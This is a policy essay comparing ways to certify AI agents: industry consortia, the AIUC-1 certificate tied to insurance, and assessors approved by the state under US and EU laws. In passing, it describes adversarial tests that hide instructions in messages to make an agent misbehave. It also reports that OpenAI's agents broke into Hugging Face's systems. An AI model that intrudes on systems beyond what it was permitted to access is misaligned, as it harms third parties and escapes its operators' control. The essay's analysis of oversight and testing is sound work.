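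The trade association later required certification by outsiders, which seemed the obvious fix. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the Tuck School of Business' account of King and Lenox's research, lists impartial checks among the features of successful programmes. It also credits their research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. They detected no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One likely reason that no effect was detected is that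 the certifiers checked each company's management system, and a plant can have excellent procedures for reviewing its emissions without reducing them. A consortium that certified agent vendors on their paperwork would risk the same result.

The industry still defends the programme. Members of the American Chemistry Council are three times safer than other chemical companies, according to 3E, which sells compliance software and interviewed the council's chief executive. Even if that is true, the reason could be that safer companies are more likely to join.

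### Weak standards, small firms and antitrust

Critics expect consortium members to agree on a standard that the weakest member can pass. Responsible Care and the vote among the nine vendors give this view some support. Defenders can reply that even a low standard helps if many vendors currently test nothing, and that publishing each agent's score would show which agents exceed it. A consortium can also change who votes. The most convincing counterexample is PCI DSS, which retailers attacked as too demanding. But the group that wrote it was mostly setting rules for other companies, while agent vendors would be setting their own.

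Small firms worry instead that larger competitors will write criteria only large companies can afford to meet. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so the shoe shop's vendor couldn't join. The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies with fewer than 100 employees $5,000 for a place in its working groups, or $10,000 if they aren't yet in the Linux Foundation. A Platinum seat, which guarantees a place on the governing board, costs $350,000, and all eight are taken.

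Low dues and open working groups help small vendors, which may gain most from a common certificate because they have the fewest people to answer questionnaires. A consortium can offer small firms a cheaper assessment, as the card companies did, but buyers then know less about the vendors they're least likely to have heard of. It would be better to scale the assessment to what the agent can do, so that an agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100 gets a short assessment whoever sells it.

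Antitrust law constrains a consortium because its members are competitors deciding whose products look safe. In 1982, the US Supreme Court held an engineering society itself liable after an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices used a position on one of the society's committees to help cast doubt on a rival's product. In 1988, the Court refused to give antitrust immunity to steel companies that had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical conduit out of the association's code.

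Neither case prevents competitors from writing standards together. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body can face if it notifies the government of its work and follows open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part. A consortium for agents would face fairly little legal risk if it published its tests, accepted any vendor that passed and let outsiders appeal. An agreement among the leading developers to delay their next models would be much riskier, even if its purpose was safety.

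## The case for a commercial certifier backed by buyers and insurers

A commercial certifier is a company that sells certification. Unlike a consortium, it doesn't have to wait for competitors to agree on criteria. But it can't force anyone to buy its certificate, so its supporters rely on the businesses that use agents and the insurers that cover them to demand it, since both lose money when agents fail. The main attempt at this is AIUC-1, a certificate sold by the startup AIUC.

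### What buyers, insurers and competition contribute

Businesses want proof before they give an agent access to their money or data. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, points out that once an AI company offers to do a customer's work, somebody has to take responsibility for it. A vendor that can address this concern with a third-party report has an advantage over one that can't.

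The history of SOC 2 suggests that buyers can create demand for certification. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how it protects confidential data. No general US law requires software companies to have one, but many business customers won't buy from a company without it. However, buyers who need the report only as a formality may accept one from the least strict auditor available.

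Insurers have a better reason to care about strictness. Suppose an insurer covers 100 vendors for $1 million each, and 5% of their agents fail badly each year. If a new test cut that rate to 2%, expected claims would fall from $5 million to $2 million, and the insurer would gain as long as the test cost less than $30,000 per vendor. A certifier funded only by fees would gain nothing from adding the test unless buyers noticed.

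Insurers can also refuse cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business with such an exclusion has a reason to look for separate cover and to accept the insurer's conditions. But a company can usually run an agent without special cover, so Neely (2026) overstates insurers' power when he argues in *AIUC $40m* that "the premium becomes the audit" and that nobody can deploy an agent that nobody will insure.

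Competition also rewards speed. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and it had its first outside auditor within seven months. Most assessments take four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A vendor with a large sale waiting will pay for a quick answer, and a certifier that takes a year will lose the work to a rival. But vendors may also prefer a rival that passes more agents.

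### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

AIUC writes in *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) that "insurance built the modern world." Supporters of the model often cite fire insurance. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with guests from AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, traces the idea to Benjamin Franklin, who helped found an early American fire insurer.

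The closest precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1893, insurers who were worried about electrical fires at the Chicago World's Fair brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. The next year Merrill opened a laboratory to test electrical products, with money from insurers' associations. Insurers could use the results to decide which equipment to accept in the buildings they covered, and many local authorities later required approved equipment. UL also sent inspectors into factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples it had tested. Manufacturers paid for the testing and inspections, and by about 1916 their fees had replaced the insurers' subsidy.

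UL shows that insurers will pay for testing when they expect to pay for the accidents, and that a private certification mark can become a condition of doing business. UL's effect on fires is harder to establish because building codes and fire brigades improved over the same years.

AI agents are a harder case for insurers. Fire insurers had decades of claims to learn from, while insurers of agents have very few, and the podcast's topics include "synthetic loss data", or simulated losses. Unlike a light switch, an agent can also change after it passes. UL tested products for the insurance industry without selling insurance, whereas AIUC does both. UL has since separated the jobs further, with a non-profit writing the standards and a listed company, UL Solutions, selling the testing.

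### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

In the first step, scoping, the vendor and the assessors define the agent to be certified. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company with several agents typically starts with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst potential failures. The shoe shop's vendor might submit one version of its web-chat agent, with tools for reading orders and issuing refunds. The agent's capabilities, design and setting then determine which requirements apply.

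AIUC's staff next collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, list the gaps and help the vendor fill them. This speeds up the process, but AIUC later judges work it has helped with.

The text AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 lists 53 requirements. AIUC has merged two of them into others, and the remaining 51 fall into six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
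|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep the shop's orders away from the vendor's other customers |
| Security | 10 | Resist instructions hidden in a customer's message |
| Safety | 12 | Avoid offensive replies and medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Don't invent a returns policy or issue an unauthorised refund |
| Accountability | 15 | Log every refund and name the person who approves changes |
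| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks or the making of weapons of mass destruction |

Some requirements are optional, including that users can pause or stop the agent and that the system flags high-risk outputs for human review. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control within a broader requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls. The shop therefore can't assume that a certified agent needs an employee's approval for a large refund. None of the 51 requirements specifically covers refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, although a vendor could include such refusals in the tests for "customer-defined risk".

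An outside auditor then examines the evidence. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, this includes production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. For the refund agent, the auditor might look at the setting that caps refunds at $100, the log of refunds the tool has rejected and the record of who approved the latest instructions.

AIUC carries out the adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. They may hide instructions in a message, ask for advice outside the agent's job or try to get it to use a tool without permission. AIUC's own standard requires vendors to appoint "expert third parties" for several of these tests, and AIUC currently fills that role, so it supplies a service that it requires vendors to use.

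Finally, AIUC reviews the auditor's evidence and its own test results, then decides whether to issue the certificate. It repeats the technical tests at least quarterly, and an auditor reassesses the controls each year.

### The auditors and the accountants' body

AIUC itself approves the auditors, though some descriptions of the scheme obscure this. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* calls Schellman an AIUC-1 auditor accredited by ANAB, a US body that accredits certifiers. But Schellman (2026) mentions ANAB accreditation only for its work on ISO/IEC 42001, and AIUC says it accredits the auditors itself.

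Schellman became the first approved auditor in February 2026. BSI, Britain's national standards body and a large commercial certifier, also takes part. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI invites companies to use "the AIUC Certification from BSI", but BSI only audits operational controls, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba received provisional approval and later full accreditation, which it announced on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). The two stages suggest that AIUC assesses auditors rather than just selling them a licence, although no outside body has to approve its decisions.

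The rules are stricter for auditors than for AIUC. According to a consultant's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace, an AIUC-1 auditor may not also sell a vendor help preparing for the audit. The rule is sensible because an auditor who designed a control would be reluctant to fail it. AIUC has the same reason to be reluctant when its staff help close gaps, and it also makes the final decision.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the criteria for SOC 2, backed the scheme. The partners' joint offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

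The two assessments complement each other. SOC 2 can show whether a former employee of the vendor still has a password to the refund system, but it wasn't designed to find out whether a customer can talk the agent into an extra refund. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the SOC 2 criteria the same month.

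The Journal of Accountancy argues that accountants are suited to this work because they already follow licensing and independence rules. A state board can discipline an accountant even if AIUC is satisfied with the audit, but the rules don't cover the tests that AIUC runs or its decision to certify. The AICPA isn't a neutral judge of the scheme, because its members sell SOC 2 audits and could sell more of them as part of a package.

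### Certified products and reported tests

Besides Intercom's Fin, the certificate holders include the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tool makers Cursor and Lovable. KPMG (2026) named all four when it announced its own certificate in August. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to audit firms, had received one in May. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the finance software company BlackLine followed in November. Fieldguide, KPMG and BlackLine each announced that it was the first of its kind to qualify. Companies evidently see some commercial value in the certificate, though later applicants won't have the advantage of being first.

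KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false statements, unsafe content and hidden instructions. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She also said that certification doesn't make an agent immune from risk and that some agents don't need it. An agent that interviews staff can leak secrets or misquote people, but it has fewer ways to lose money than one that pays refunds.

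The reported numbers of tests vary. Schellman and Fieldguide both refer to "thousands" of adversarial scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with KPMG's figure. ai-era.pages.dev reports more than 2,000 for UiPath, an automation company. AIUC's requirements for outside testing partly explain the variation, because they set a minimum frequency but no minimum number of tests. The amount of testing probably depends on what the agent can do, so a buyer should ask for the figure for the specific product.

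KPMG also joined the AIUC-1 consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders that advises on the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the certification was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG is a certificate holder and an adviser on the criteria, and may become a business partner. AIUC therefore had more at stake than one fee, though nothing suggests that this affected the result.

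### What the insurance covers

Certification can give a vendor access to insurance for its agents' mistakes. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained both certification and insurance, and its co-founder Mati Staniszewski presented the insurance as part of the benefit to customers in Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If a certified agent causes a covered loss, the vendor can claim on its policy, and the customer is more likely to be compensated than if the vendor had to pay from its own funds.

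At its launch AIUC claimed that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the company described the insurers behind the policies only as "the world's most trusted". The limit would easily cover a $200,000 refund fraud at the shoe shop, but it would leave $150 million unpaid in the worst case in Neely's account of AIUC's reasoning, in which a $20 coding agent causes $200 million of damage.

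Agents can also fail together. If the 100 insured vendors in the earlier example all use the same model, a single trick might work on every agent in the same week and produce $100 million in claims. Fire insurers reduce this risk by covering buildings in different cities, but agents in different cities may run on the same software. A cautious insurer would therefore limit how many agents it covers that run on any one model.

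The insurance also gives AIUC no reason to care about losses that nobody claims for. A customer who is wrongly refused a $60 refund will probably complain to the shop or give up.

### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's answers

Lenny Zeltser sets out the main objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which agents, tools and data the assessment covers. The shoe shop's vendor could have an agent certified that only answers questions about deliveries, leave out the one that pays refunds, and still advertise itself as certified.

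AIUC has since proposed definitions of an agent and of the wider system around it, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, not for its own standard. Its submission still partly answers the objection. AIUC says that its certificate applies to "identified" systems, and recommends that assessment records state the configuration, the approved limits and any open findings. The missing definition would matter much less if buyers could see such a record and checked it, as Zeltser advises, to find out whether the refund tool was covered.

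Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC-1 limits the harm somewhat, because the auditor neither runs the adversarial tests nor decides whether to certify. AIUC could reject a file with too little evidence, but it can't easily see what a lenient auditor chose not to examine, such as a second refund tool that the vendor forgot to mention.

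Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC holds most of the roles in the scheme and also sells the insurance. Each certificate brings it business, and no outside body accredits its decisions. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each step. The problem of certifiers depending on the companies they assess also affects schemes without insurance.

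AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. This argument is more convincing the more of each loss AIUC bears. If it bore 10%, a $5 million claim would cost it $500,000, probably far more than it earned from the certificate. If the insurers behind it bore the whole loss, AIUC would lose only commission and some of the insurers' goodwill. And if a certified vendor buys no insurance, AIUC has no claim to pay. AIUC could strengthen its reply by publishing its share of the losses and the proportion of certificate holders it insures.

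AIUC also declares its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also asked the Board not to prescribe any particular certification framework. These positions are sensible, and unusual for a company trying to establish its own standard. But AIUC still has a conflict of interest, which accreditation by an outside body would address more directly.

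### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

Even an honest certifier can end up with untrustworthy customers. Benjamin Edelman found evidence of this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006. Websites could then pay for a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. A seal is most valuable to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so bad sites have more reason to apply if they can get one as easily as good sites.

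Edelman took about half a million popular websites from an internet provider's records and checked which had seals. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests to see which sites led to spyware or spam, by downloading their software and signing up with new email addresses. He found that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, although that seal was only a weak sign of quality.

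The study shows that a visitor who relied on the TRUSTe seal would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. It doesn't show that most buyers of seals are dishonest, since about 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission also alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

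Whether the same thing happens with AI agents depends mainly on how many careless vendors the tests catch. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors have careless agents. All 20 apply for a certificate, along with 40 of the 80 careful vendors, and the careful ones always pass. If the careless ones also pass, a third of the certified vendors are careless and none of the uncertified ones are. If the tests catch 10 of the careless vendors, 20% of each group is careless and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. If they catch 18, fewer than 5% of the certified vendors are careless, compared with 31% of the rest.

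AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe on this point. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves, while AIUC tests the agent by attacking it and the auditors inspect its code and logs. Corporate buyers can also ask for the full report, which few online shoppers would have read.

Zeltser warns that vendors may satisfy some of AIUC's safety and society requirements through documentation alone. His warning fits the two society requirements, which both allow a vendor to "implement or document" its safeguards. It fits the safety requirements less well, because three of them call for outside testing at least every three months.

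Edelman's comparison also involved two different standards. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor checked for spam and spyware, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still count as untrustworthy. Buyers of agents could be misled in a similar way if they treated a certificate for one agent as approval of everything the vendor sells.

Many of the companies AIUC has certified so far are well known and have reputations to protect, so careful vendors may have sought certification first. If so, certified agents could fail less often than others even if the assessment improved none of them. Running the same attacks on both groups would show whether buyers are right to prefer certified agents, but vendors that expect to do badly have little reason to take part.

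## The case for independent certifiers approved by the state

A state can make careless vendors take part in an assessment, which neither buyers nor insurers can reliably do. It can also decide who is fit to carry out the assessment. Under this arrangement, an independent body assesses the agent, and a public authority approves that body and can withdraw its approval.

### Harm to people outside the sale

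If an agent costs the shoe shop money, the shop can demand better testing or change vendors, but other people harmed by an agent have no such choice. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained them.

Suppose the shop's agent can also write to couriers' computers to arrange returns, and a flaw gives it a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage to the couriers and their other customers. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so a $50,000 test that removed the flaw would be well worth buying. But if the vendor, the shop and their insurers expect to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the test saves them only $20,000, so they will skip it. An honest commercial certifier wouldn't help, because none of its customers would want the test.

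Courts could make the vendor pay for all the damage, but the couriers may struggle to prove which agent caused it, and a vendor with 30 employees doesn't have $20 million. A state can require the test before any damage occurs.

A state can oversee the certification of AI agents without running the tests itself. In Britain, the government sets the annual roadworthiness test for cars, private garages carry it out, and officials can withdraw a garage's authorisation if it passes unsafe vehicles. Approving 20 assessors of AI agents and rechecking a sample of their work would take far fewer government experts than testing thousands of agents. Those experts would still need to know enough to recognise a bad assessment.

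### From regulatory markets to IVOs

The idea of state-approved assessors for AI goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to meet the government's targets, and one that missed them could lose its licence.

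Regulators could also compete by being lenient, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when one of them misses its targets. That is feasible for wrongful refunds, which happen every day, but much harder for rare disasters. If a good regulator's clients have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a bad one's have a 2% chance, the government will see no disaster in five years about 95% of the time with the good regulator and 90% with the bad one. It would have to judge both on their methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

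Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs) and takes no corporate donations, brought a voluntary version of the idea to US legislatures. In its model, the state sets safety goals, approved IVOs develop the technical criteria, and companies decide whether to apply. A company that passes gets a seal of approval and some help in court if someone sues it. Hadfield has endorsed this version, saying that Connecticut's law turns the concept into "a working framework".

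A law that makes certification voluntary is easier to pass, but it loses much of the reason for involving the state, because the vendor whose agent might damage the couriers' computers can choose not to apply.

### What the US laws and bills require

By December 2026, four states had passed laws on independent assessment of AI. The table compares them with three proposals.

| Measure | Who is covered | Who approves the assessor | Is assessment compulsory? | What it earns | Status |
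|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Assessors of AI systems and models | Government Operations Agency | No | Evidence a court may consider | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | People who sell certain AI audits | The same agency registers them | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Nothing extra for the developer | Law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Developers who volunteer their models | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Law; pilot from October 2027 |
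| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No authority; the law sets conditions | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No | Nothing yet | Law ordering a study |
| Ohio HB 628 | Assessors who want a licence | Attorney General | No | A licence for the assessor | Bill |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year | Compliance with the law | Federal discussion draft |
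| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Yes, twice a year | Compliance with the law | Federal bill |

Only the Illinois law and the two federal proposals would require companies to be assessed, and all three concern developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. None of the measures would require an assessment of the shoe shop's agent.

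Under the first version of California's SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified product then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version replaced this plan with a state commission that would write two levels of standards, one for complying with the law and a more demanding one for best practice.

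Business groups objected to the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field AI affects, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fathom sponsored the bill.

The version Governor Newsom signed in September omits the commission and the presumption. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one. An IVO must have enough technical expertise and be free of the assessed company's control, but the company may pay it at market rates. Developers don't have to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified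 under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

California will therefore approve assessors without certifying any AI. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system or model. Since the law covers systems "in operation" as well as models, an IVO could assess the shoe shop's agent. The shop's vendor would gain little in court from an assessment, so it would probably pay for one only if customers asked.

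AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without joining a public register, and the public can report misconduct, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

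Connecticut is the first state to authorise a trial of the full IVO model. The General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in March 2031. The Act leaves applicants to set many of the goals, although Fathom describes the state as setting them. Each applicant must list the harms it aims to prevent, propose an acceptable level of each risk and suggest how to measure it. The department can then accept or reject the application.

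The reward for companies is narrow. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within what the IVO verified. It can't use the verification against the state, and it loses the benefit if it was reckless, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. A customer who is wrongly refused a $60 refund has probably suffered neither injury nor property damage, so verification would not help the shoe shop's vendor in that dispute.

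The Act uses the word "models", although Fathom and others describe the pilot as covering AI systems or products. An IVO must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment context, which suggests that deployment matters to verification. Whether an IVO can verify a configured agent may depend on how the department interprets "models".

One of the Act's best provisions lets the department drop an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The timetable is less convincing, because the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and IVOs will have to apply, win approval and verify some models before there is anything to evaluate.

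Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but no public authority approves them.

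The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Much of the law requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so an auditor might find that a developer had followed a fairly weak one. But the framework must address risks from the company's own use of its models, a weak point in OpenAI's release reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, perhaps because they already do much of what it requires.

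An early version of Virginia's HB 797 would have added rules for independent verification organizations to the state code. The enacted version only asks a legislative commission to study whether such rules are feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The state budgeted $25,000 for the study (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), which would pay for a few months of one analyst's time.

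Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the Attorney General license independent verification organisations (IVOs) that are independent of the AI industry. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so an Ohio licence could mean very different things from one IVO to another. The bill will lapse if legislators don't pass it by the end of 2026.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license and discipline independent verification organizations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would have to give an IVO unredacted records and access to staff. CAISI could refer violations to the Attorney General. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, so Illinois might lose its audits if the federal version were weaker.

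The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months to verify that they are controlling catastrophic risks. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. For now, federal policy relies on the voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies.

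### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU regulates more of the agents that ordinary people meet, but it usually relies on the companies that make them to check them. Its AI Act classifies systems mainly by use. The high-risk uses include ranking job applicants, judging loan applicants and deciding school admissions. For most of these uses, the provider itself checks that the system meets the Act's requirements and signs a declaration.

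Two groups of systems may need a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated after checking its competence and independence:

- Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The provider can assess these itself if it fully applies the relevant European standards, but needs a notified body if it doesn't or if the standards don't exist.
- AI that is part of a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift. If that law requires a notified body, the body also checks the AI.

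The shoe shop's agent isn't high-risk under the Act, although customers must be able to tell they're dealing with an AI. A recruitment agent that rejects 10,000 applicants a year is high-risk, but its maker can still assess it without an outside assessor.

The Act's preamble attributes this partly to outside certifiers' limited experience with AI. The European Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for more uses. Meanwhile, national authorities can demand a provider's documents and order it to fix or withdraw a system. This arrangement is stronger than the internal certification most US vendors use, because the person who signs knows an official may read the file.

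Companies also have longer to prepare, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. These are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

### Should the government do the testing?

A public agency could also test AI and decide whether companies can release it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists government approval before release among the current proposals, alongside IVOs, a single semi-independent tester and outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

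Some governments already test frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute does so with developers' cooperation. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do it. The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI both license IVOs and run its own evaluations.

Government testers have two clear advantages. They don't need repeat business from the companies they test, and they can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. A commercial laboratory may not be allowed to know enough to design a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

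But a government agency has to compete with AI companies for the same experts, usually while offering less money. Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps, funding limits and political changes could weaken even a public body that only approves assessors, and these problems would do more harm to a body that ran all the tests itself. There might also be no other assessor to notice its mistakes.

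In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes combining regulation with third-party testing. The regulation would be modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Qualified third parties would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This makes sense for a handful of frontier models but would be hard to justify for every agent that issues refunds, since even aviation regulators delegate most of their certification work.

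### How Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work

Kalkar and colleagues would give IVOs a narrower job than the word "certifier" suggests. An IVO would test a defined system and report what it found, and others would decide what to do about it. For a recruitment agent, the process would look roughly like this:

1. Legislators decide that recruitment agents need independent assessment.
2. A standards body sets the minimum requirements and acceptable test methods, and research institutions check that the methods measure what they're supposed to.
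3. A fund administrator assigns an IVO that is approved for this kind of work and pays it from a pooled fund.
4. The IVO records its plan before testing, carries it out and reports the results.
5. If the vendor refuses to hand over information, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the vendor disputes a result, a panel of other IVOs reviews it.
6. Employers, regulators, insurers and courts decide how to use the findings.

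A separate designation body would approve IVOs for particular kinds of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically assess hacking tools. The body would recheck a random selection of assessments, the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. It could order new tests at an IVO's expense, bar the IVO from taking new work or revoke its approval. The body needn't be part of the government. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees in the United States, as an example.

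The design makes it hard for any one organisation to hide a bad assessment. An IVO that wants to please a vendor still has to satisfy the designation body, and a vendor can't replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

The proposal would also be slow. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' own figure. A dispute that went to the arbitration authority and then to a panel could easily outlast the version of the agent that caused it. A small employer may also not know what to do with a report full of findings. Buyers like certificates because someone qualified has already judged the evidence and given a yes or no, and this proposal leaves that decision to them.

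Kalkar and colleagues would reserve the process for agents that need it. To identify them, they suggest looking at how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, what data it uses and whether people can contest its decisions. Internal testing would sometimes be enough. By these criteria, the shoe shop's agent, with its $5,000 daily limit, probably wouldn't need an IVO.

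### Capture, cost and unreliable tests

The companies with the most to lose from strict assessors will try to influence whoever approves those assessors. They also have much of the knowledge the approver needs. California's law, for example, requires its agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Formal independence may not help much if assessors and developers come from the same small community. Kalkar and colleagues quote Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who worry about "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and a shared view of which risks matter.

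State approval has failed to prevent this kind of problem before. US regulators officially recognised the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Supporters can fairly answer that companies have even more influence over internal and consortium certification. A public agency at least has to publish its criteria, and California's law requires IVOs to report funding changes that affect their independence. Approving several IVOs with different backgrounds would also help, provided companies couldn't pick the most sympathetic one.

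Cost is a more practical worry. The evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on SB 813. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An assessor that had to buy the credits might have investigated less, but accepting them makes it dependent on the company it is investigating.

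The cost of investigating a major incident is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary assessment, though. The cost of assessing a recruitment agent would depend mostly on how many tools it had and how much the testers could reuse. California's agency must try to accept existing audits that meet similar requirements, which should avoid some duplication. The state's own work may be harder to fund. Connecticut's department has to run its pilot "within available appropriations", so it could have very few staff to supervise five IVOs.

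The tests may not be good enough for a state to rely on. Researchers still find it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they intend, says the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and people disagree about which risks matter most. When the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed AB 1405, they called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

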